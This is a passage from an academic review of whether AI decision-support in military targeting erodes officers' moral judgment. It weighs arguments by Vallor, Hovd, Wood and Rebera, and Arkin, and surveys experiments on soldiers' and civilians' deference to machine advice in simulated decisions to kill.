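Hovd's account starts from Braverman, who was chiefly concerned with workers' loss of power to their employers. Armies, hospitals and courts exist to secure a public good, so Hovd thinks the concern for them is instead whether the institution still works well. He therefore finds it "largely ethically unproblematic" if ethical knowledge that professionals used to hold as intuition now resides in technology and institutional structures.

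If engineers made Hallam's software flag children's clothes on washing lines, and the flag worked, then on Hovd's view the army would lose little that matters, even if Hallam herself stopped noticing the clothes. Vallor could reply that the flag covers only what an engineer foresaw, and would miss a pram by the door. The army would then need someone who still looked at the footage, though not every officer would have to.

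Hovd also argues that skills depend on their surroundings. A trumpeter who plays well near sea level plays worse at high altitude. In 1951 the American professional basketball league widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 feet to 12, and tall stars such as George Mikan scored fewer points with the same height and skill.

Hovd sees an officer's surroundings as mainly institutional, made up of the roles, rules, customs and equipment through which people in an army act together. He follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that commanders and subordinates need different kinds of prudence, one for giving orders and another for carrying them out. A subordinate must still consider whether an order serves the common good. But nobody can defend a country alone, so she exercises military prudence only as part of a collective effort, and what counts as good judgment depends partly on her role in it.

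Hovd uses the theory of extended cognition to explain how an institution can be part of someone's judgment. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that things outside the head can form part of a person's thinking. In their best-known example, a man with a failing memory looks up a museum's address in his notebook, which does for him what memory does for other people. Shaun Gallagher and Anthony Crisafi later applied the idea to legal institutions, which help people reach conclusions that nobody could reach in their head.

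Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe a drone strike in which one team establishes that the target is a combatant, another identifies civilians nearby, a third assesses proportionality and a fourth delivers the weapon. If Hovd is right, the judgment that the strike is acceptable belongs to these people together with their files, screens and procedures. If the army disbanded the team that looks for civilians and told the others to assume there were none, everyone who remained would be as skilled as before, but the resulting judgment would be much worse.

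*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) draws on an analysis of 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war and ending with the execution of an attack, and concludes that there is no single moral decision-maker.

Hovd does not need to refute critics of extended cognition, who object that a notebook can help a mind without being part of it. Disbanding the team does the same damage whether the team was part of the officers' thinking or only an aid to it. He admits that applying the theory to military ethics needs more work. He also points out that if moral thinking depends on institutions that vary with time and place, it is hard to explain why its conclusions should bind everyone.

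### When the number of strikes changes the moral question

Hovd worries most about the increase in scale. Drones lowered the cost of air power, the training it required and the risk to pilots, so the United States could use more of it. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, defended drone strikes on Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders by arguing that nothing about the technology as such made them unlawful, and that precise targeting kept the war limited. Hovd answers that this defense leaves out how many strikes there were and how living beneath the drones harmed civilians. An individual operator may see too little of the campaign to notice either. Hovd therefore expects deskilling more among leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign, than among operators.

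Targeting software could have a similar effect. Suppose 20 officers each approve 30 strikes a shift, and each strike will probably kill one civilian. Each officer finds the likely death acceptable for every strike she approves. Together they accept about 600 deaths in one shift, but none of them has weighed that total. Lawyers may not consider it either, because they usually assess proportionality one attack at a time. An army that has never struck so many targets may have nobody whose job is to ask whether the campaign justifies the total.

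Hovd's drone example is weaker evidence that leaders have lost an ability. He identifies something they should have considered but does not show that earlier leaders considered it. Crewed bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War. Koh was also defending a policy in public, so his argument is a poor guide to what officials had noticed in private.

Even if Hovd is right about the drone campaign, "deskilling" is an odd word for it. A leader who faces a harder problem with the same abilities has not lost a skill, and no machine has taken away her practice. The word matters because the remedies differ. The officers Vallor describes need more practice, while the institutions Hovd describes need people with the information, authority and incentives to judge a campaign as a whole. Güneysu blurs this difference by quoting Hovd's phrase "removing human ethical know-how" as a definition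 of moral deskilling, but Hovd uses it to describe a common fear about automation, then argues that the greater danger lies elsewhere.

### Warriors and soldiers

In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2023), Guha and Galliott accept that the moral effects of advanced weapons are critically important, but argue that deskilling may be an inadequate or even inappropriate concept for studying them. Hovd's reading of Braverman suggests one reason this might be so, since deskilling is a concept about workers' power and may not apply to an officer's conscience.

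Rebera and Wood also object to treating "the warrior" and "the soldier" as one figure. In common usage, a warrior faces the enemy in person and proves himself by courage and honour, while a soldier serves in a disciplined force and carries out a role under orders. Technology can affect these ideals differently. Robert Sparrow, whose work they discuss, argues that drone pilots have little need for courage, loyalty, honour or mercy. They face no danger, do not fight alongside their comrades, and often kill as part of a committee, so an individual pilot might not be free to spare the target.

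Long before Maven, staff at headquarters had little chance to practise a warrior's virtues, but their work may call every day for a soldier's care, restraint and willingness to question an order. Vallor lists courage and honour alongside integrity and compassion, and refers to "warfighters", "soldiers" and the military profession without distinguishing between them. Researchers who wanted to measure moral deskilling would first have to decide which of these virtues to test.

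Guha and Galliott's remaining objection is that fears of deskilling depend on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. This is a reasonable objection to some extent for the armed robots in Vallor's 2013 paper, but less so for decision-support systems, which armies already use. The effect of these systems on officers is still speculative. Guha and Galliott call for a more careful approach and offer only preliminary suggestions for one.

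### How much judgment there was to lose

Vallor's fear assumes that officers exercised a good deal of moral judgment before the software arrived, which a sceptic can doubt. Armies already had rules of engagement that set out when troops may fire, tables for estimating civilian harm, legal advisers, and lists of approved and forbidden targets. In her years with raw files, Hallam might have had a case in which headquarters had put a man on a list and the rules defined what counted as identifying him. A table estimated two civilian deaths, and her orders required a general's approval only above five. A lawyer cleared the strike. Once she had established that the man was in the house, she may have had little left to decide.

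The sceptic can add that this was an improvement, because a family's survival should not depend on which officer is on duty. Marcus Schulzke, another scholar Rebera and Wood discuss, favours rules because they make soldiers' conduct more uniform and easier to check. He thinks armies can impose stricter rules on remote crews than on infantry under fire, because the crews are better rested and can delay a decision without risking their own lives. Neil Renic has traced a similar change in soldiers' ideals, from readiness to face danger towards restraint and following the rules of war.

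Vallor can accept much of this history. As Hovd describes her concept, moral deskilling can result from managerial innovations as well as technological ones, so procedure alone could cause it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, likewise warns that judgment may atrophy when checklists, interfaces and algorithmic prompts displace it. Hallam might therefore have lost moral skill before she saw her first recommendation. But the software would then have caused less of the loss, and switching it off would not restore her judgment.

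Rebera and Wood challenge the sceptic's assumption that rules leave little to judge. They argue that a rule and a good character both give a clear answer in easy cases, but that in hard cases the rule only seems clear and someone must interpret it. If a rule gives a very clear answer where the moral considerations are very unclear, they see reason to suspect the rule. Hallam's table predicts two deaths and her limit is five, but she must still judge whether killing two bystanders to reach this man would be excessive. The limit only determines who makes that decision, so an officer who treats every strike below it as permitted has stopped applying the rule of proportionality.

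Hovd retells an example from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching infiltration routes on the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came towards them with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. Scharre says the laws of war made her a lawful target. The team knew without needing a rule that shooting her would be wrong, and nobody suggested it, even when they later discussed how the mission had failed.

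Rebera and Wood describe how, in 2023, Ukrainian drones pursued a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The drone pilots suspected a trap but hesitated, and officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered his capture. A rule protecting soldiers who surrender could help Anitin only after somebody judged that he was surrendering. The case also fits Hovd's argument, because the pilots' hesitation might not have saved him without officers who had the authority to change the mission.

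Neither case involved a targeting cell working through a ranked list. They show that judgment can survive in forces with many rules, but not how often officers at headquarters used theirs. In some commands, the lawyer or the general may have done most of the interpreting. Rebera and Wood reply that people at every stage, from gathering intelligence to dropping bombs, make choices that rules do not settle. That is plausible, but some of these choices may be too small to teach an officer much, even when repeated. The sceptic has good reason to lower the estimate of what software takes away, but not to zero.

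Somebody must also write the rules and set the limits. Filler places much of a commander's responsibility at this stage, before any operator sees a target, and compares the commander to a ship's captain. A captain who is asleep when her ship collides through negligence still loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her. If procedure has removed judgment from the targeting cell, the judgment of the people who design the procedure matters more, which strengthens Hovd's case for looking at leaders.

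### What each view predicts

If Vallor is right, tests without the software should show that veterans' skills have decayed and that newcomers have failed to acquire them. If procedures had already replaced most individual judgment, the software should make little difference to either group. Rebera and Wood's argument implies that a test of routine targets could miss a real loss, since judgment matters most where the rules are hard to interpret.

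On Hovd's view, an organisation's judgment can get worse even if every officer still passes a test of individual skill. Suppose a cell has three analysts who check each target independently, and each catches 70 percent of mistakes. All three will miss the same mistake 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The army then installs software and keeps one analyst per target. She still catches 70 percent, as her yearly test without the software confirms, but the cell now misses 30 percent of mistakes instead of about 3 percent. The real difference would be smaller, because people who study the same footage tend to make the same mistakes.

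Testers would have to examine whole cells as well as individuals to detect this. They could plant mistakes in an exercise and count how many reach the point of a strike. They could also include a series of strikes that look acceptable one by one but would together destroy a town's hospitals, and see whether any commander objects. Little research of this kind exists. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews.

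A cell might do badly in such an exercise because its officers lack skill or because its structure is poor. Testers could separate these explanations by bringing in officers who had learned to judge targets without the software and giving them the same roles, rules and workload. If these officers caught many more mistakes, lost or missing individual skill would explain at least part of the problem. If they did just as badly, Hovd's explanation would be the more likely one.

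## The case that machine assistance can protect or improve moral judgment

Vallor and Hovd disagree about whether automation damages officers or institutions, but both expect damage. Other writers think machines can help. One argument, from virtue ethics, is that an officer with too much to decide will judge the gravest cases better if software takes over some of the rest. Another, based only on outcomes, is that if officers with machine help kill fewer civilians by mistake, the help may be worth having even if they lose some skill.

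### The overloaded commander

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, start from a position close to Vallor's. They hold that a person of practical wisdom sees what a situation calls for in a way that nobody could write down as a program. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but ignore that he is bathing, which could make an officer hesitate to kill him even if the law allows it. They are especially wary of opaque systems, whose users cannot see how an input led to an output, and by default they would not use one.

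Wood and Rebera make an exception because they think a person has a limited amount of judgment in a given period. Fatigue, stress and too many simultaneous problems use it up, and rest restores it. A veteran uses much less of it than a novice on the same decision. When it runs low, people overlook information and make dangerous mistakes, so a commander should reduce her load or step away for a while.

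Their main example is a commander whose adversary has not declared war or attacked but is mobilising aircraft and ground units on a large scale. She can handle this, but she foresees that she will no longer be able to judge everything reliably if the enemy opens another front, adds a new kind of threat or begins sabotage behind her lines. Her superiors and subordinates have no capacity to spare, and simpler, more predictable software would not reduce her workload enough. If she carries on alone, small lapses may go unnoticed until they add up to a disaster. To keep her own judgment for the decisions that need it, she could instead let an opaque system analyse surveillance data or launch interceptors under preset conditions. She could even give it the whole targeting cycle, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

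To do this well, she has to know how much more she can handle and have the honesty and courage to admit her limits. She must also judge quickly, because choosing a system and setting its limits uses up some of her capacity for judgment too. Wood and Rebera think she can't replace this assessment with a general rule, although a rule can prompt her to think again when her intuition departs from it. If an officer lacks this self-knowledge, they want her superior to withhold the system from her.

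That safeguard is weakest in their own example, where her superiors are as busy as she is and would need to have recognised her weakness before the crisis. Fatigue may also impair her self-assessment, so she would do better to plan the handover while she is still fresh.

Major Hallam's position differs from that of the commander, who chooses to delegate for a limited time because an enemy is setting the pace. Hallam's army installed its software permanently and largely sets its own pace, so if she cannot study forty targets properly in a shift, her superiors could send her twenty. Overload is a good reason to delegate only when nobody can reasonably reduce the load, which is more often true of missile defence than of a planned bombing campaign.

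### Delegating without losing the skill

Wood and Rebera answer the deskilling objection by arguing that the commander normally decides for herself, so she should delegate too irregularly to fall out of practice. They imagine a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 down to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks during the day should end it very near 0. If she ends it at 40, she delegated decisions she could have made, and she should consider how to assess herself better next time.

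Zero is a strange target because it leaves a commander nothing for an attack at midnight. A prudent commander would keep a reserve. But then, even if someone could build the meter, she could not tell from a reading of 40 whether she had delegated too early or planned sensibly.

The rule may also deprive newcomers of practice. A novice uses more judgment on each decision, so she reaches her limit and has reason to delegate sooner. Lieutenant Marsh would hand over more than Hallam even though she has more to learn. Wood and Rebera advise inexperienced officers to put off using opaque systems, if possible, until they have learned to judge. This would protect Marsh in quiet periods but not in an emergency.

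They concede that commanders may always hand over one kind of task first, because that frees the most capacity, and that their skill at it may then decline. They know of no sure way to prevent this, but they hope self-reflection will help officers gain humanistic skills in exchange for the technical ones they lose. In a targeting cell, the first task to go would probably be searching footage, which takes a lot of time and looks like a technical chore. But searching footage is also how an officer comes to notice children's clothes on a washing line. If she stops doing it, she may lose moral perception along with the technical skill.

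### Whether judgment runs down with use

Psychologists have argued for years about whether mental capacity runs down in this way. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, some participants do a tiresome task, such as crossing out the letter "e" under complicated rules, while others do an easy version. Everyone then does a different task that also requires self-control.

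Early results seemed to show a strong ego-depletion effect. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report that their meta-analysis of published studies found an effect of d = 0.62, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. Another team corrected for bias in small studies and got a figure close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, which did not reproduce the effect. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objected that their version of the letter task was too weak because participants no longer had to form a habit and then override it.

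In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried to meet such objections by asking experts in the field to propose suitable tasks. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, they found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Their data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of the size they expected. When they included the 30 percent of participants their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and significant. In an exploratory analysis, the effect also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue.

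The effect of tiredness on self-control is clearer after longer effort. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested self-control in 2,078 people across 14 samples, some of whom had first spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from a sudden cue. The tired people scored between 0.31 and 0.35 standard deviations worse than the rested people. At 0.33, and with normally distributed scores, about 63 percent of tired people would do worse than the average rested person, compared with 50 percent if tiredness made no difference.

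Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist and prominent critic of ego depletion, finds this evidence convincing but thinks it shows only ordinary fatigue. His *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* points out that fatigue usually sets in after hours of effort, and that in the dominant theories tired people become less willing to exert themselves, not less able. Defenders of ego depletion have moved toward a similar view. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) calls the effect well established but says the refined theory emphasizes that people conserve energy rather than run out of it.

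These experiments measured self-control in simple tasks rather than judgment, so studies of working professionals are closer to the commander's case. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and calls reach both groups more or less at random. The tired nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and the fresh ones about 36 minutes. If fatigue made nurses think less, the tired ones should have fallen back more often on their usual rating or chosen higher ratings to be safe. They did neither more than the fresh nurses did, and a comparison of calls before and after breaks gave the same result.

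This is better evidence than most in the field, although the two comparisons used only about 9,600 and 4,900 of the calls. Andersson and colleagues say a weaker or context-specific effect remains possible. They also measured how ratings shifted, not whether they were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average.

Studies that do report decision fatigue often rely on the time of day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 percent of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and in 8.0 percent between 4 and 5 p.m. Exemptions from duty also fell, from 7.8 to 5.6 percent, while antibiotic prescriptions and X-ray referrals showed no consistent trend. Sick leave and exemptions are relevant here because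 the doctor must weigh a soldier's welfare against the needs of the unit. But soldiers who come at eight may be sicker than those who come at four. In pilot data from the Swedish advice line, Andersson and colleagues also saw a time-of-day pattern that looked like decision fatigue, but it was absent when they compared tired and fresh nurses at the same hour.

Part of Wood and Rebera's argument survives this evidence. They treat two problems as one, having too much to decide at once and having already decided too much. If ninety decisions arrive in an hour and each takes a minute, the commander cannot make them all, however rested she is, so she has good reason to delegate some. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that she should delegate decisions she has time to make in order to preserve her judgment for later. Hours of hard work probably do make people somewhat worse at some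 tasks, but nobody has shown that each decision uses up part of a limited supply of judgment.

If fatigue mainly makes people reluctant to think hard, as Inzlicht suggests, a tired commander will find delegation attractive whether or not she could still decide well. She may believe that her judgment is exhausted when she is only unwilling to use it. The same reluctance would lead Hallam to approve a recommendation without opening the footage. A rule that officers should delegate when they feel depleted could therefore encourage habitual approval in the people most prone to it.

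### Fear, anger and civilian deaths

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose prediction about machine ethics Vallor accepted for the sake of argument, is mainly concerned with who gets killed. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can combine information from more sources. It could also report violations by the soldiers it works with.

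Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq to show how much room for improvement there is. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. These troops had practised making decisions in war, and some had evidently learned the wrong lessons. Vallor's argument would be stronger if combat experience reliably produced restraint.

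Arkin wrote about autonomous robots, and some of his reasons do not apply to an officer reading recommendations. Hallam already works far from danger, so she gains nothing from a machine that does not need to defend itself. The survey describes troops under fire, not headquarters staff. Hallam still has emotions even though her software has none, and an officer who wants revenge could approve the software's targets more eagerly than she would have searched for her own. Arkin also lists pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes, and software that supplies more targets does not relieve that pressure.

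His point about information applies much better. If a sensor detects a family behind a wall, Hallam learns something she could not have known through virtue alone. But people under stress can misread good information. Arkin thinks "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to what they already believe, contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. An officer with decision support could still make that error, though a robot might not.

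The argument from outcomes depends on whether officers make fewer mistakes when they use software. Arkin's survey is evidence of human failings, not of machine performance, and in 2010 he thought it too early to say whether his own project would succeed. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he proposes that armies should accept the technology only if it outperforms soldiers at avoiding noncombatant casualties. He has also written that he does not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such, but that present civilian casualties are unacceptable.

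In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that states should spare their soldiers unnecessary moral and psychological risk as well as the risk of death. He thinks an autonomous weapon only has to follow the laws of war as reliably as weapons under human control to help do this. Fewer soldiers would suffer guilt and trauma, and designers, testers and regulators would share the blame for mistakes. He compares this to having a panel of eleven people decide on a strike instead of one commander, because each person bears less of the burden even if the panel decides no better.

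Riesen's argument applies poorly to decision support, partly for a reason he gives himself. He grants that diffused responsibility might lead a drone pilot to kill unjustly more often, but says it cannot change the behaviour of an autonomous weapon. An officer with decision support still makes the decision, as the pilot does, so a sense that engineers share the blame could make her less careful. His claim that machines allow more cautious attacks is more useful here. If software shortens the search for targets, the army can use the time saved to take a second look at each house, though whether it does so depends on what its commanders want.

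### When better help outweighs lost skill

A calculation with invented figures shows how the argument from outcomes could work. Suppose a skilled officer judging alone makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases. With software, officers make mistakes in 4 percent, but over the years they lose their skill, and an officer who has lost it makes mistakes in 20 percent of cases when the software is missing or useless. Call the share of such cases *q*. The total error rate, in percent, is then

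4 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q* = 4 + 16*q*.

This rate stays below the skilled officer's 10 percent if *q* is under 37.5 percent. If officers somehow kept their skill while using the software, the rate would be 4 + 6*q* percent.

| Share of cases without useful help | Software, skill lost | Software, skill kept | Skilled officer, no software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 10% |
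| 20% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 10% |
| 37.5% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 10% |

At 5 percent, the software prevents 520 mistakes in every 10,000 cases even though officers have lost their skill. Keeping the skill would prevent 50 more. On these figures, someone who cares only about outcomes should want the software, and should also want to preserve the skill if the drawbacks are small.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the aided error rate stays at 4 percent. That rate may depend partly on officers catching the software's mistakes. Suppose the software alone is wrong in 8 percent of cases and a skilled officer catches half of its mistakes, leaving 4 percent. If an officer who has lost her skill catches only a quarter, the aided rate rises to 6 percent. At *q* = 5 percent, the total error rate is then 6.7 percent, and lost skill adds 240 mistakes per 10,000 cases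 instead of 50. The total is still lower than the error rate of a skilled officer working alone, but only while *q* is below about 29 percent.

A missing recommendation is also less dangerous than a wrong one that looks right. Hallam knows she has no help when the screen goes blank and can often postpone the strike, but she may follow the software when it misidentifies a house with high confidence. If officers made mistakes in 60 percent of such cases instead of 20 percent, assistance would reduce total error only when *q* was below about 11 percent.

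Failures can also come in clusters. A failure rate of five percent could mean two bad cases in each of Hallam's shifts, or an enemy disabling the system for 18 days of the year. If the army makes five times as many decisions on those days as on others, about 21 percent of its cases fall on them, and the yearly error rate is 7.3 percent instead of 4.8. A software flaw can also mislead every cell that uses the system in the same way on the same day, whereas officers working from raw files would make at least some different mistakes. Wood and Rebera warn that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes are possible, so they could hardly estimate *q* in advance.

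An error rate also doesn't measure how many strikes an army carries out. If the error rate is 4.8 percent, an army that uses the software to attack a little more than twice as many targets makes as many mistakes as before. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because armies buy such software partly to strike more targets.

The calculation also ignores the severity of mistakes. Four mistakes that each kill six civilians cause 24 deaths, more than the 20 caused by ten mistakes that each kill two. Mistakenly sparing a legitimate target counts the same as killing a family. The calculation also depends on knowing the right answer, which nobody does for disputed judgments about proportionality, and it leaves out the intrinsic value that Vallor sees in moral skill.

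## Whether people defer to machines in decisions to kill

Vallor's argument applies only if officers approve recommendations out of habit. Researchers have tested how far people follow a machine in simulated decisions to kill. Their results look almost contradictory, probably in large part because the tasks differed.

### Cadets who ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a university course in military ethics. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The gunner sat in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, controlled a remote weapon with a mouse, and was allowed to fire only after positively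 identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, and the cadet either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

The researchers filmed role players in two scenes and made 12 versions of each. In one scene, a person in military or civilian clothes comes out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approaches a soldier. In the other, a man or woman walks past a soldier with a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software draws, and others had no labels. The labels were sometimes wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with humanitarian law and the rules of engagement.

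The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly. The researchers estimated the effect separately for each scene and for clearer and blurrier footage. In the table, a positive number means more correct decisions than average, and the number in brackets is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate.

| Scene | Resolution | Correct labels | No labels |
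|---|---|---|---|
| Person leaves cabin | Higher | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.21) |
| Person leaves cabin | Lower | 0.14 (0.30) | −0.55 (0.31) |
| Person walks past | Higher | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.15 (0.34) |
| Person walks past | Lower | −0.27 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.43) |

The estimated effect of labels is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so the 95 percent range runs from −0.41 to 0.41 and does not rule out an effect. These numbers are in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of a wrong one. In the clearer cabin clips, the model implies that cadets decided correctly about 70 percent of the time on average. The data are compatible with correct labels raising that to 78 percent or lowering it to 61. If wrong labels had the opposite effect, the gap between correct and wrong labels could be about 17 percentage points, which would be large in a real campaign. The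 estimates for the other three sets of clips are even more uncertain on the log-odds scale.

The estimate closest to statistical significance is the −0.55 for blurry cabin clips, where cadets seem to have done worse without labels. With eight estimates, one result like this could easily arise by chance.

What the person carried mattered far more in the cabin scene. If the model is an ordinary logit, its estimates imply that in the clearer clips cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the person had a camera, which means they shot the person with the camera roughly seven times in ten. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on their own eyes, but in these camera clips doing so usually led to the wrong decision, and the cadets needed a correct label. The published estimates combine rifle and camera clips,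 so they cannot show whether labels helped in the camera clips alone. An officer can exercise independent judgment and still wrongly shoot someone by disregarding a correct warning that the person is unarmed.

Dobos and colleagues told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and they suggest this warning may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. They also think people may trust what they see over information from a system they don't understand. They don't claim that such software will never influence soldiers.

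The experiment also differs from Major Hallam's work in a targeting cell. The labels named objects, but did not recommend a strike, rank the strangers or give a confidence score. The cadets watched the stranger directly, whereas Hallam's software may propose a man as a target because his phone records resemble a suspect's, which she cannot check by looking at him. Each cadet saw 12 clips in a single session, while Hallam receives forty recommendations in a shift. The experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically follow a machine, but it could not have detected a habit of approval that takes months to form.

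### Simulated drone strikes

People followed the machine much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which tested 135 university students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. Each participant flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs in turn, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

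A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant, who did not know that its responses were random. She answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation a drone strike causes. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were theirs.

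When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online participants 67 percent. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their first answer. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72 percent to 54 percent among the students, and from 65 to 41 percent in the online group. Online participants changed their answers 65 percent of the time even when the adviser was a machine that did not look human and displayed its verdict in a text box.

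Participants had only a fading memory of a symbol to compare with the robot's answer. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to follow an adviser you believe is better at the task, and the online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. If a participant is right 72 percent of the time and the robot 80 percent, and they make mistakes independently, the robot will be right in about 61 percent of their disagreements.

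Participants were wrong about the robot, but they had little chance to discover this, since the researchers never told them which answers were correct. The robot disagreed in six of the 12 trials, whereas a robot that was right 80 percent of the time would have disagreed with the students in four or five. Few people would notice that difference. Holbrook and colleagues rightly call this behaviour overtrust, but the mistake was more in what participants believed about the robot than in a refusal to think. Participants who kept their answers had also been more confident at the start. Among the students, initial confidence averaged 66 out of 100 for those who kept their answers and 49 for those who switched.

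People were also less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. This suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice, at least among volunteers who were under no pressure to find more targets. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine.

The experiment separates deference from lost skill unusually clearly, because each participant's first answer measures what they could do alone. The students could do the task moderately well but often gave up correct answers. They had only just learned the task, so they had no long-practised skill to lose.

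Holbrook and colleagues suggest that armies might reduce overtrust by requiring people to spend time deliberating before they see the AI's advice. Asking for a first answer does not seem to be enough, since their participants gave one and still reversed it in most cases where the AI disagreed. Having to record her own verdict before seeing the recommendation would keep Hallam in practice, but she might still approve many of the software's mistakes.

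### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the shape of its wings and tail. They answered, received a suggestion supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They did ten rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look, and in the harder rounds one of the identifying features was hidden. Participants did not have to decide whether to fire.

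Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. People's use of the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in training. A brief introduction to AI could therefore make an officer more deferential than no introduction, although the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of teaching them about AI.

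In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report giving the same task to 236 future officers, all cadets at West Point, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything needed to identify the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

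Those percentages understate how often people followed bad advice, because they appear to count every easy trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. In a separate analysis of wrong advice alone, the modeled rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Both groups were far less deferential than Holbrook's participants.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably inflated. AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets should have received it about 524 times across five easy rounds. The researchers counted nearly all of these trials, 516, and treated anyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the algorithm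 agree would apparently count as rejecting it. If the count did not include such cases, cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten.

West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but this comparison cannot establish that. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, averaging 77 percent in the practice rounds. The civilians averaged 52 percent on a question with two possible answers, which is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against skill as the explanation, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly.

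The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference. The cadets seem to have responded to the claim about the adviser's reliability, which is what an army would want if the claim were true.

Kahn and colleagues would like to see similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers. Cadets expect to use such systems in combat but have not yet done so, and they have never answered to a commander for the number of targets they approve.

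### Errors in real operations

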